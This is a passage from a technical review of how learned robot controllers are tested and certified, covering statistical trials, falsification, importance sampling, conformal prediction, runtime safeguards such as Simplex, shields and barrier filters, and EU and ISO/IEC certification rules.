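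The Toyota researchers ran 50 physical trials for each combination of task, controller and condition. The evaluators did not know which controller was running, the trials ran in random order, and an image overlay helped the evaluators put the objects in the same places each time. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the recordings and disagreed with 2.3% of the success ratings. Even 50 trials without a failure would only have shown that the failure rate was likely below about 6%.

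Researchers can reduce the number of trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, score each trial between 0 and 1, so that a robot gets partial credit for completing part of a task. They start with an evidence value of 1 and after each pair of trials multiply it by

1 + ξ·(score of new controller − score of old controller)

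where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program adjusts using earlier trials. If the new controller is no better, this value does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Researchers can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and declare the new controller better, with at most a 5% risk of a false claim. With ξ fixed at 0.5, this would take eight pairs in a row in which the new controller succeeds completely and the old one fails completely. On existing data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number.

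Recording times as well as successes can also help distinguish models. Arkhangelskiy had four models move objects between bins and compared how long each took per object, counting an unrecoverable failure as an infinite time. After 25 attempts with each of four objects, comparing times distinguished two of the models from each other, but comparing success rates did not. The two best models remained indistinguishable.

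These methods help developers choose between controllers, but they give substantial partial credit to a robot that completes most of its task and then drops a patient. A certifier needs to know how often the chosen controller fails dangerously.

### Searching for failures

Falsification finds failures with fewer runs by using the result of each run to choose the next. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes the most prominent approach. A program gives each simulated run a robustness score, which measures how far the run was from violating the specification, and then looks for conditions that lower the score.

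For the braking robot, the score could be the gap that remains when it stops. If the robot starts to brake at 1.0 m/s, it stops with 1.0 m to spare. At 1.5 m/s the remaining gap is 0.75 m, and at 1.9 m/s it is 0.19 m. A test that records only success or failure would show three successes and no trend, but the shrinking gap leads the program to try higher speeds, and at 2.1 m/s the robot hits the worker.

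Search programs use the scores in different ways. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its random sampling towards conditions that produced low scores. Other programs build a tree of possible runs by adding small disturbances during the simulation. These searches suit safety properties but not liveness properties, such as eventually reaching the shelf.

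Elimelech and colleagues search through whole environments for violations. Their program starts with the robot's run in one environment, makes a small change to that environment, and simulates again only the part of the run that the change affects. It keeps branching from earlier results until it finds a violation. In tests on a car with a neural controller for avoiding obstacles, this method outperformed the alternatives. It treats the controller as a black box, so it also works for networks with camera inputs.

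Random testing can put an upper limit on a controller's failure rate under the tested conditions, while falsification only shows whether failures can be found. The four-legged robot that Shi and colleagues' attacking network toppled every time did not fall in 1,000 random trials, which limits its failure rate under random pushes to about 0.3%. Engineers can't calculate an accident rate from the falls, because the network chose the pushes. A run of 1,000 unsuccessful attacks also would not justify a bound of 0.3%, because the network may have been searching in the wrong place.

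### Importance sampling for rare failures

Importance sampling also concentrates tests on dangerous conditions, but keeps track of how common those conditions are. Let P(x) be the probability of condition x in real use and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A failure under a condition that the tester draws 500 times too often counts for only 1/500.

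Suppose the floor is wet in one run out of 1,000, and the braking robot always hits the worker on a wet floor and never on a dry one. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. If the tester makes the floor wet in half of 100 simulated runs, about 50 fail. Each failure is weighted by the real probability of a wet floor divided by the simulated one, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.1%, with a typical error of about a tenth of that value. Ordinary random testing would need about 100,000 runs for the same precision.

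He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used this estimator on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning. They estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000, so an ordinary test would take about 2,800 runs to produce one failure. They trained a network to predict which terrain was risky and used it to collect training data for a second controller, which takes over when the predicted risk is high. This reduced the failure rate to 1.47 in 10,000.

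They also tested a real arm, controlled by π0.5, on picking up a banana. Over 50 weighted trials, a similar procedure reduced the estimated failure rate from 11.2% to 3.7%. But the weights were so unequal that the 50 trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

The method can also give a badly wrong answer without warning. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) points out that it can fail when the tester's sampling does not cover the relevant conditions. If the braking robot also failed whenever a worker was kneeling, but the tester almost never simulated this, the estimate would probably stay at 0.1%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore combines importance sampling with a search for unknown failure regions. But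 no search can correct a wrong P. If the floor is actually wet in one run out of 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated runs are cheap, but a simulator's errors can bias the result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct this bias by running some tests both ways:

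estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first average covers many simulated scenes, and the second covers a smaller number that the researchers test in both simulation and reality. If a controller succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated scenes, but does 10 percentage points worse in reality than in simulation across 50 paired scenes, its estimated success rate in reality is 80%. The uncertainty depends mainly on how much the difference varies from scene to scene, so a simulator that is always 10 points too optimistic would be much more useful than one that is right on average but wrong about individual scenes.

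In one study, researchers tested imitation-trained controllers on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. In one experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated scenes to 60 scenes tested both physically and in simulation narrowed the confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, which reduced the number of physical trials needed for that precision by over a quarter. In another experiment, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the correlation was close to zero, adding simulated scenes did not reduce the number of physical trials needed.

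These savings are small compared with the millions of hours needed to bound the rate of rare accidents. The correction also can't reveal a type of failure missing from the simulator unless that failure occurs in one of the few real trials.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose a program predicts a robot's stopping distance, and an engineer measures how far the robot overshoots the prediction in k stops. To get a limit that holds with probability 1 − α, the engineer sorts the k errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

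r = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 stops and α = 0.05, r is 19, so the limit is the largest of the 19 errors. If that error was 8 cm, there is at least a 95% probability that the next stop will overshoot by at most 8 cm.

If the 19 earlier errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, then the next error has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. This is true for any network and any shape of error distribution. But the guarantee no longer holds when the robot moves from dry floors to wet ones, when its brakes wear, or when someone retrains it, because the errors are then no longer exchangeable.

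The 95% is also an average over all the conditions in the sample. If one stop in 30 takes place on a ramp, the limit could be wrong on every ramp and still be right 95% of the time overall. The method also needs many trials. With fewer than 19 stops, r exceeds k and the method gives no finite 95% limit. For a one-in-a-million error rate, the engineer would need 999,999 stops.

### From a small controller to a large one

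Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, used conformal prediction to extend reachability analysis to controllers that work from images. These controllers had learned by reinforcement learning to balance a pendulum, drive a car up a hill and keep a pole upright on a cart, all in simulation. The images have too many pixels for reachability tools, so the researchers analysed small substitutes:

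1. They divided the starting states into regions and trained small networks to imitate the image-based controller. The small networks receive positions and speeds instead of images.
2. A reachability program computed an over-approximation of the states that the robot can enter under each small network.
3. In each region, the researchers started 60 pairs of runs from random states, one run with each controller, and recorded the largest distance between the two paths.
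4. Conformal prediction turned the 60 distances into a 95% limit, which here is the 58th smallest.
5. The researchers enlarged the reachable set by this limit. If the enlarged set was still inside the goal, they counted the starting states as verified.

Where the limit was too large, they divided the region further and trained new small networks. They compared the results with simulations from a fine grid of starting states and with a simpler method that used conformal prediction without reachability analysis.

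| System | Safe states verified, conformal prediction alone | Safe states verified, combined method | Verified states that were safe, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 99.9% |
| Car on a hill | 46.9% | 72.1% | 97.9% |
| Cart and pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 100.0% |

The combined method verified more of the safe states, and it was nearly always right when it judged a state safe. This is one of the few reachability results for a controller with thousands of inputs, but it is weaker than an ordinary reachability proof. The conformal limit applies to a starting state drawn at random, so some starting states in a verified region may still lead outside the enlarged set.

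The method also relies on each state always producing the same image. When the researchers added noise to the pendulum's state before generating the image, the share of safe states they could verify fell to 52.7%. With a real camera, changing light and unfamiliar clothing would break exchangeability. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of state variables. The cart and pole has only four state variables and already needs 625 regions, with 60 pairs of runs in each.

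### What millions of miles can miss

Waymo has tested its driverless cars on a scale that no maker of warehouse or care robots has reached. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough that their rate can be measured well over this distance. If a type of accident never occurred in those miles, we could conclude only that it happens less than about once in 90 million miles.

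On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The department called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets.

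The ban does not contradict the crash analysis. Waymo says that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. An average over all miles can also hide poor performance in a situation that makes up a tiny share of them. The miles are also weak evidence of whether a correction has worked, as the repeated incidents after May show. To test the next correction, Waymo has to count how many construction closures the new software handles properly, and its cars encounter closures far less often than ordinary roads.

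## Safety mechanisms that act while the robot runs

Tests cannot rule out rare failures, and proof methods do not work on the largest networks. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by leaving the network unverified and proving properties of a runtime safeguard, a much smaller mechanism between the network and the motors. The safeguard monitors the controller during operation and overrides it when needed, much as an emergency stop does on an ordinary machine.

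### Proving the safeguard instead of the network

Suppose a network with billions of parameters replaces the small braking network, and nobody can predict its commands. Engineers add a short program that runs every 0.1 s. It works out what d and v will be at the end of the period if the robot carries out the network's command, then calculates d − v², the gap that would remain after an emergency stop from that point. If the result is zero or more, the program passes the command on. Otherwise it brakes the robot at 0.5 m/s².

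When the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s with 1.5 m to go, the margin d − v² is 0.06 m. The network commands an acceleration of +0.5 m/s². If the robot followed that command for 0.1 s, it would be moving at 1.25 m/s with 1.3775 m to go, and the margin would be about −0.19 m, too late to stop. The program therefore brakes instead. After 0.1 s of braking, the speed is 1.15 m/s, the distance is 1.3825 m, and the margin is still 0.06 m.

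The proof relies only on the facts that full braking never lowers the margin d − v² and that the program lets through only commands that leave this margin at zero or above. If the margin starts at zero or above, it therefore stays there, whatever the network commands. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it stays valid when a company retrains the network. It also doesn't require the 1.9 m/s limit that the small network needed, provided the robot can measure the distance from far enough away.

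Engineers still have to verify that the program and the braking equation are correct, that the distance sensor is accurate, and that the program always finishes in time. This is easier than verifying the network because the program is a few lines long and depends on two quantities. But the proof still assumes a dry floor and a worker who stands still. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, a robot approaching at 1.2 m/s would hit the worker at about 0.8 m/s even if the safeguard worked as designed. If the worker might walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the program would have to start braking 3.84 m away instead of 1.44 m, and the robot would spend much more time braking for people who were standing still.

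### Switching to a simple controller

The braking program is a small example of the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a high-assurance controller that keeps the robot stable and safe, and a decision module that switches between them. The high-assurance controller need not be able to do the robot's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex.

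Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. In one, a network balances a pendulum on a rotating arm, with a simple linear controller as the fallback. The researchers estimated the set of states from which the fallback can bring the pendulum back upright, and enclosed part of it in an ellipsoid

xᵀPx < 1

where x lists the two angles and their speeds, and P is a table of constants. When xᵀPx reaches 1, the fallback takes over. The network regains control only when the value has dropped below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

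Strictly, the monitor should test the predicted next state, as the braking program does, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues left out this check to save computing time. They argued that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and no command did this in their experiments. Even this simple safeguard therefore rests partly on testing and is not fully proved.

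Their other system is a rover that learned by deep reinforcement learning to drive along a corridor. The monitor uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, to limit the rover's speed near obstacles and stop it when they are very close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 ms. When they doubled the network's commands to imitate a hacker, the monitor cut the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course. An attacker could not reach the monitor because it ran, with the lidar and motor software, in a separate virtual machine without internet access.

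The researchers set the rover's safety zones by experiment because its wheels slipped on the floor. They kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that a Simplex system can leave the network in control only within the fallback's certified region. If engineers can certify only a small part of the states from which the fallback would recover, the fallback takes over too early. Their system chooses among several fallbacks during operation to enlarge the region.

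A safety check that looks further ahead also makes the fallback take over more often. In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) simulated a TurtleBot whose network had been trained without obstacles. Every 0.2 s, a program over-approximated the set of states the robot could reach, and a simple avoidance controller took over if that set touched an obstacle. This fallback controlled the robot 27% of the time when the program looked 10 steps ahead and 32% when it looked 30 steps ahead, partly because the over-approximation grows with every step. The researchers assumed that the fallback was safe but did not prove it.

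Stopping is a good enough fallback for many wheeled robots. But a legged robot may fall if it stops mid-stride, and a robot arm that lets go may drop what it is holding. The decision module has no fallback to switch to if engineers cannot name a safe state and a simple way to reach it.

### Shields

A shield leaves the choice of action to the network but removes the unsafe options. For a robot with a finite number of states and actions, a program can compute the safe set in advance:

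1. It marks every state that counts as a collision.
2. It marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more states to mark.

The unmarked states form the safe set. During operation, the shield blocks every action that could lead out of this set, and at least one action always remains available.

Suppose the braking robot has three possible actions: brake at 0.5 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 0.5 m/s². At 1.2 m/s and a distance of 1.5 m, holding its speed would bring the margin to −0.06 m, so the shield allows only braking. At the same speed and a distance of 1.6 m, holding its speed would leave a margin of 0.04 m, so the network can choose either to hold its speed or to brake.

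Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, point out that the first shields for reinforcement learning worked only with finite lists of states. For robots with continuous states, they generate a short program instead. This is their shield for a pendulum:

K = −1.91·η + 0.99·ω

if |c − K| > 0.22, use K; otherwise use c

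Here η is the angle from upright, ω is the turning speed, c is the network's command and K is the command of a linear fallback. To find the fallback, the software starts with a standard linear controller and computes all the starting states from which that controller keeps the pendulum within its limits. If any required starting state is missing, the software uses it as a counterexample to adjust the controller and repeats the calculation.

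The researchers tested such shields on eight simulated systems, with networks of 0.4 to 7 million neurons. None of the 1,000 shielded runs of each system broke a safety limit, compared with 7.9% of runs without a shield. The shields intervened 313 times per 1,000 runs on average, while an older method based on barrier functions intervened 473 times.

The proof shows only that the fallback is safe on its own, in a linear approximation of the physics. It doesn't cover switching between the fallback and the network, which depends on the threshold. The software set the threshold to 0.22 by running simulations. When the researchers used random thresholds instead, 11.7% of runs were unsafe, a higher rate than with no shield.

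The interventions also made the systems slower to settle. On average, the networks took 13.3 steps alone and 23.6 with shields, while the shields' linear controllers took 25.1 alone. The shields therefore removed nearly all of the networks' speed advantage over the linear controllers. The method also requires the safe states to form a convex region, such as a range for each variable, so it cannot describe a room with an obstacle in the middle.

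### Changing the command as little as possible

A barrier-function filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. It uses a barrier function B, such as d − v², whose value must not fall below zero. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the optimisation problem that the filter solves at every step. In the notation of the braking example, it is

minimise (a − a_net)²

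subject to B(next state) ≥ ρ·B(present state)

where a_net is the network's command, a is the command the robot carries out, and ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. At 1.2 m/s and 1.5 m, with the network commanding +0.5 m/s², the solutions are as follows.

| ρ | Filtered command (m/s²) | Margin after 0.1 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.060 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 0.054 |
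| 0.5 | −0.37 | 0.030 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

With ρ = 1, the margin is never allowed to shrink, so the robot would have to brake fully even 20 m from the worker. With ρ = 0.9, the filter leaves every command unchanged at 20 m and makes the robot brake almost fully at 1.5 m.

The problem is even simpler for a robot whose command u is its velocity. If the time steps are short, the condition becomes ∇B·u ≥ −αB, where ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest and α plays the role of ρ. When a command violates this condition, the filter replaces it with

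u + ∇B·(−αB − ∇B·u)/‖∇B‖²

For example, let B be the distance to a wall and α be 2 per second. If the robot is 0.2 m from the wall and the network commands 1 m/s towards it, the filter reduces this to 0.4 m/s. The filter leaves any sideways movement unchanged, whereas a Simplex system would have stopped the robot. However, Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth.

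Finding B is difficult, and *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) calls it exceptionally difficult for legged robots, whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground. Engineers often use a simplified model of the body, and the guarantee may not hold if the model omits a contact.

A network trained to serve as the barrier function B still has to be verified. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tested a learned barrier filter on a simulated wheeled robot, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They explain that training usually enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled states. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) also warns that a shield based on an unverified certificate has no guarantee of correctness.

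### Filters on walking robots

Shirwatkar and colleagues predict collisions by simulation instead of using a barrier function. Their four-legged robot walks using a network that takes desired footholds as input. The filter simulates the next five footsteps, and if it finds a collision, it tries 512 variations of the footholds in each of three rounds and combines the best ones. In cluttered simulated scenes, the filter worked better than two others based on simplified models, but the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per run. The filter also worked on a real robot, using an external computer and a map of all obstacles prepared in advance.

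The robot was less safe when one version of the filter ran six rounds of computation instead of three. Planning steps with a predicted violation fell from 9.1 to 6.5, but time steps with actual contact rose from 28.6 to 45.8. Each calculation took 0.64 s instead of 0.26 s, and the robot had moved on before the new plan arrived. Most of the remaining contacts happened while a leg was swinging or when the network took an extra step. The filter sets where the feet should land, but the unverified network still controls how they get there. The researchers claim no formal guarantee.

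A filter that only prevents failure can also prevent the robot from doing its job. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that must cross a 25 cm gap with a controller trained for walking. In 1,000 simulated attempts, the robot rarely crossed with a filter that only avoided falls and collisions, because nothing in that filter favoured crossing. Another filter also required the robot to reach the far side, but the robot often fell on landing. The most successful filter changed the commands so that the robot could still cross, land and stay upright afterwards, and it also worked on the real robot. Such a filter needs a description of the task as well as the danger.

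### Training with and without the filter

A network trained without a filter can get into states where a filter added later has to correct it constantly. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) measured this on a two-legged robot that has to keep its footsteps within limits. On a scale where 1.0 is the worst controller tested, adding a filter to a finished network reduced violations to 0.23. Training the network with a reward for safe steps reduced them to 0.13 without any filter. Using both the reward and the filter resulted in no violations.

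Training with a filter carries a different risk. Yang, Werner and colleagues trained controllers to steer a simulated robot around obstacles and tested each type in 1,000 environments.

| Used in training | Success with a filter | Success without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

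The network trained with only a filter performed worse when the filter was removed than the network trained with neither. The filter had corrected the network's dangerous commands during training, so its training never included their consequences. If such a filter fails in operation, the robot is more dangerous than one trained without a filter.

The researchers then trained a humanoid with both the filter and the reward. They ran it without a filter because noisy estimates of the robot's state make filters difficult to use on real hardware. The humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed steps 30 cm high. But removing the filter also removes any guarantee it provided, and in the navigation test, controllers trained this way still failed in 73 of 1,000 runs.

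### A small verified controller beneath a large planner

Verification is easier if the large network only chooses a path and a small one controls the motors. Nath and colleagues did this with motion planners, networks that generate a path from an image, a text instruction or a starting position. Such planners often have millions of parameters. The controller that follows the path has two hidden layers of eight neurons each, and verifiers can handle networks of that size. The method works as follows:

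1. The planner generates a path.
2. A reachability program computes where the robot can go when the small controller follows this path, for every starting state in a stated range and every disturbance up to a stated size.
3. If the reachable set touches an obstacle or misses the goal, the program discards the path. Otherwise it stores it.
4. During operation, the planner proposes a new path and the robot follows the most similar one in the store.

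Verification doesn't have to analyze the planner's network, because a finished path is just a list of numbers. In simulations of a drone moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% of the paths from one planner were safe as generated, and 94.4% were safe when the small controller followed them. For the certified paths, the researchers proved safety across the whole range of starting states. The improvement was greater when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model for images and text, planned paths for a wheeled robot, where only 16% of 50 runs were safe before the researchers rejected the paths that failed verification.

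The proof also covers failures that sampling is likely to miss. In one scene, a million random simulations produced seven collisions, while a single reachability calculation showed that a collision might occur.

Like other reachability proofs, this one depends on the accuracy of its equations of motion, and the calculations are slow. For a drone with 12 state variables, verifying a five-second flight took 2,153 seconds, so engineers have to prepare the store in advance. If a new obstacle appears, a program can check it against the stored reachable sets in about 0.12 seconds, but there may be no safe path left. The robot also loses some of the planner's flexibility, since it follows a stored path instead of the one the planner has just proposed.

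### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs needs only examples of normal operation, whereas the safeguards described so far need a definition of which events are dangerous, such as collisions. The monitor scores how much each input differs from the training data. For example, it can compare the network's activations with those recorded in training, or run several networks and measure how much their commands differ. If the score exceeds a threshold, a fallback takes over.

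The threshold is hard to set. If 1% of ordinary inputs exceed it and the robot processes ten inputs a second, the monitor will give 360 false alarms an hour. To get only one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, engineers would have to raise the threshold until just one ordinary input in 288,000 exceeded it, and the monitor would miss many unusual inputs. Waiting until several inputs in a row exceed the threshold makes alarms more reliable, but it leaves the fallback less time to act.

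Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs can also raise false alarms and miss real failures. A worker in a new jacket may trigger an alarm even though the network would have braked correctly. In CoinRun, a level with the coin in a new place contains only familiar objects, so a monitor might detect nothing unusual while the agent runs past the coin. Nesti and colleagues list such monitors as a possible addition to Simplex but did not test them. The alarm based on a robot model's internal features worked far better in simulation than on a real arm. Monitors can reduce failures, but at present they cannot replace a safeguard backed by a proof.

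Every safeguard also depends on its sensors. As with proofs, allowing for small sensor errors doesn't help if the sensors miss the worker altogether. A second copy of the same detection software would probably miss the worker too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. Nesti and colleagues' rover follows this principle, with a monitor that uses only lidar and not the camera.

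A safeguard that uses lidar can keep a robot at a distance from objects, since lidar can measure how far away an object is without recognising it. It works less well for a care robot that has to touch people, because lidar can measure the distance to a patient's arm but cannot show whether the arm is injured. A safeguard for that robot can limit the force and speed of every contact, but it would need much richer sensing to tell a helpful touch from a harmful one.

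## How standards and laws treat learned controllers

Engineers have certified emergency stops, light curtains and the software behind them for decades. Their standards are meant for machines made of parts with known failure rates and programs that people wrote and can read. A trained network is neither, so certifiers have to work out which requirements still make sense.

### What conventional certification asks for

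Conventional certification asks for a hazard analysis, requirements traced to code, review, structural test coverage and a failure rate per hour.

Hazard analysis starts from possible injuries and looks for their causes. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a manufacturer to set out the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and remove or reduce it where necessary. Most of this works for a learned controller, because a robot hitting a worker is a hazard whatever computes the commands. The probability of injury is harder to estimate. On an ordinary machine, engineers examine how each part could fail, but a network's neurons have no assigned jobs, so the safest assumption is that the network might issue any command the motors can carry out.

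Tracing works less well for neural networks. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires developers of critical software to link every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. The backward links reveal functions that nobody asked for. With a network, engineers can trace a requirement to a term in the reward, a range in the simulator or a test, but not to particular weights, so they would have had no backward link to reveal the Breakout network's reliance on green dots.

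Reviewers can't interpret a learned controller's weights, but they can read the reward formula, the simulator settings and the training code. Reviewing these may reveal errors before physical trials begin. Toyota researchers found an error in their training data only after finishing their trials.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. A network can easily reach full coverage, but this is little evidence that the network is safe. The braking controller makes two decisions, whether h1 is on and whether h2 is on. A test at 3 m and 1 m/s turns both on, and a test at 2 m and 1 m/s turns both off. These two tests satisfy even the strictest coverage rule in DO-178C, yet the robot still runs into the worker at 3 m/s. Coverage is informative for hand-written software because different situations use different lines of code. A network runs the same few lines of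 multiplication in every situation, and its weights determine how it responds to each one. Some researchers instead count how many neurons the tests activate, but for the braking controller the first test alone would score 100%.

### Performance levels and integrity levels

The last requirement, a failure rate, applies to safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. ISO 13849, the main standard for machine controls, grades them by performance level, from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. The last column of the table shows how many hours a manufacturer would need to run the system without a dangerous failure to demonstrate each level by testing alone, with 95% confidence.

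| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding integrity level | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 30 million |

Integrity level 4, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, has no counterpart in ISO 13849.

Engineers choose the required level by asking how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the braking robot works near people all day and could permanently injure them, its emergency stop needs level d when a worker can usually step aside and level e when not.

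Manufacturers normally calculate the level instead of testing for millions of hours. Suppose a stop circuit has a single channel that fails dangerously once in 100 years on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so the failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls within level c. To reach level d or e, the manufacturer can add a second channel and circuits that detect when either has failed.

This arithmetic describes random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same conditions produce the same error every time. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development methods for software, with stricter ones at higher levels. From level 2 upwards, the standard's 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

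A network's wrong commands are systematic too, so a manufacturer can't calculate their rate from the reliability of the computer chip. A second channel doesn't help if it runs a copy of the same network. The manufacturer can measure the rate only through testing or operation, which for levels d and e takes millions of hours with unchanged weights.

### Guidance on AI in functional safety

ISO and IEC addressed this mismatch in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety that sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and find methods to show that it has them. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. A small decision tree might belong in Class I. A vision-language-action model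 that had to prevent injuries by itself would probably belong in Class III.

The report also distinguishes usage levels, which describe how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions in a safety-related system | A network that triggers the emergency stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that tells a technician a brake looks worn |
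| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | A tool that writes or checks safety software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller whose mistakes trigger the emergency stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that reads parcel labels |

The same network can face very different demands depending on what the manufacturer uses it for. Nobody can certify a product against a technical report, because it contains guidance rather than requirements. ISO and IEC designed TS 22440 to succeed the report, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. Another report, ISO/TR 22100-5, relates machine learning to the general standard for machine risk assessment and is available in German as DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2022).

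### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. While preparing it, the European Commission questioned whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before selling a product. The final law requires an outside examination of learned safety functions, but it doesn't ban them or require them to be interpretable.

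The requirement covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and such systems built into machines. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, the European Union justifies this by citing the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, lists three procedures. An independent organisation, called a notified body, can examine a specimen of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine each unit.

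A notified body has to examine only the learned safety system, not the rest of the machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years.

Other rules apply to every control system, learned or not. The European Union requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations, so the logic may contain errors as long as something prevents them from hurting anyone. The machine must also not drop anything it is holding, which is demanding for a robot that learned to grasp by trial and error.

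Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also tell operators, in terms they can understand, what it is going to do and why. Accurately explaining why it is about to turn left is much harder for a robot than announcing the turn.

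### Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving

Most learned controllers stop learning before they are sold, and lawyers and certifiers disagree about whether such a network is "self-evolving" under the EU Machinery Regulation, which doesn't define the term. The recitals exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition because it can no longer learn, but it may not meet the second, because its behaviour came from training and nobody programmed it in the usual sense.

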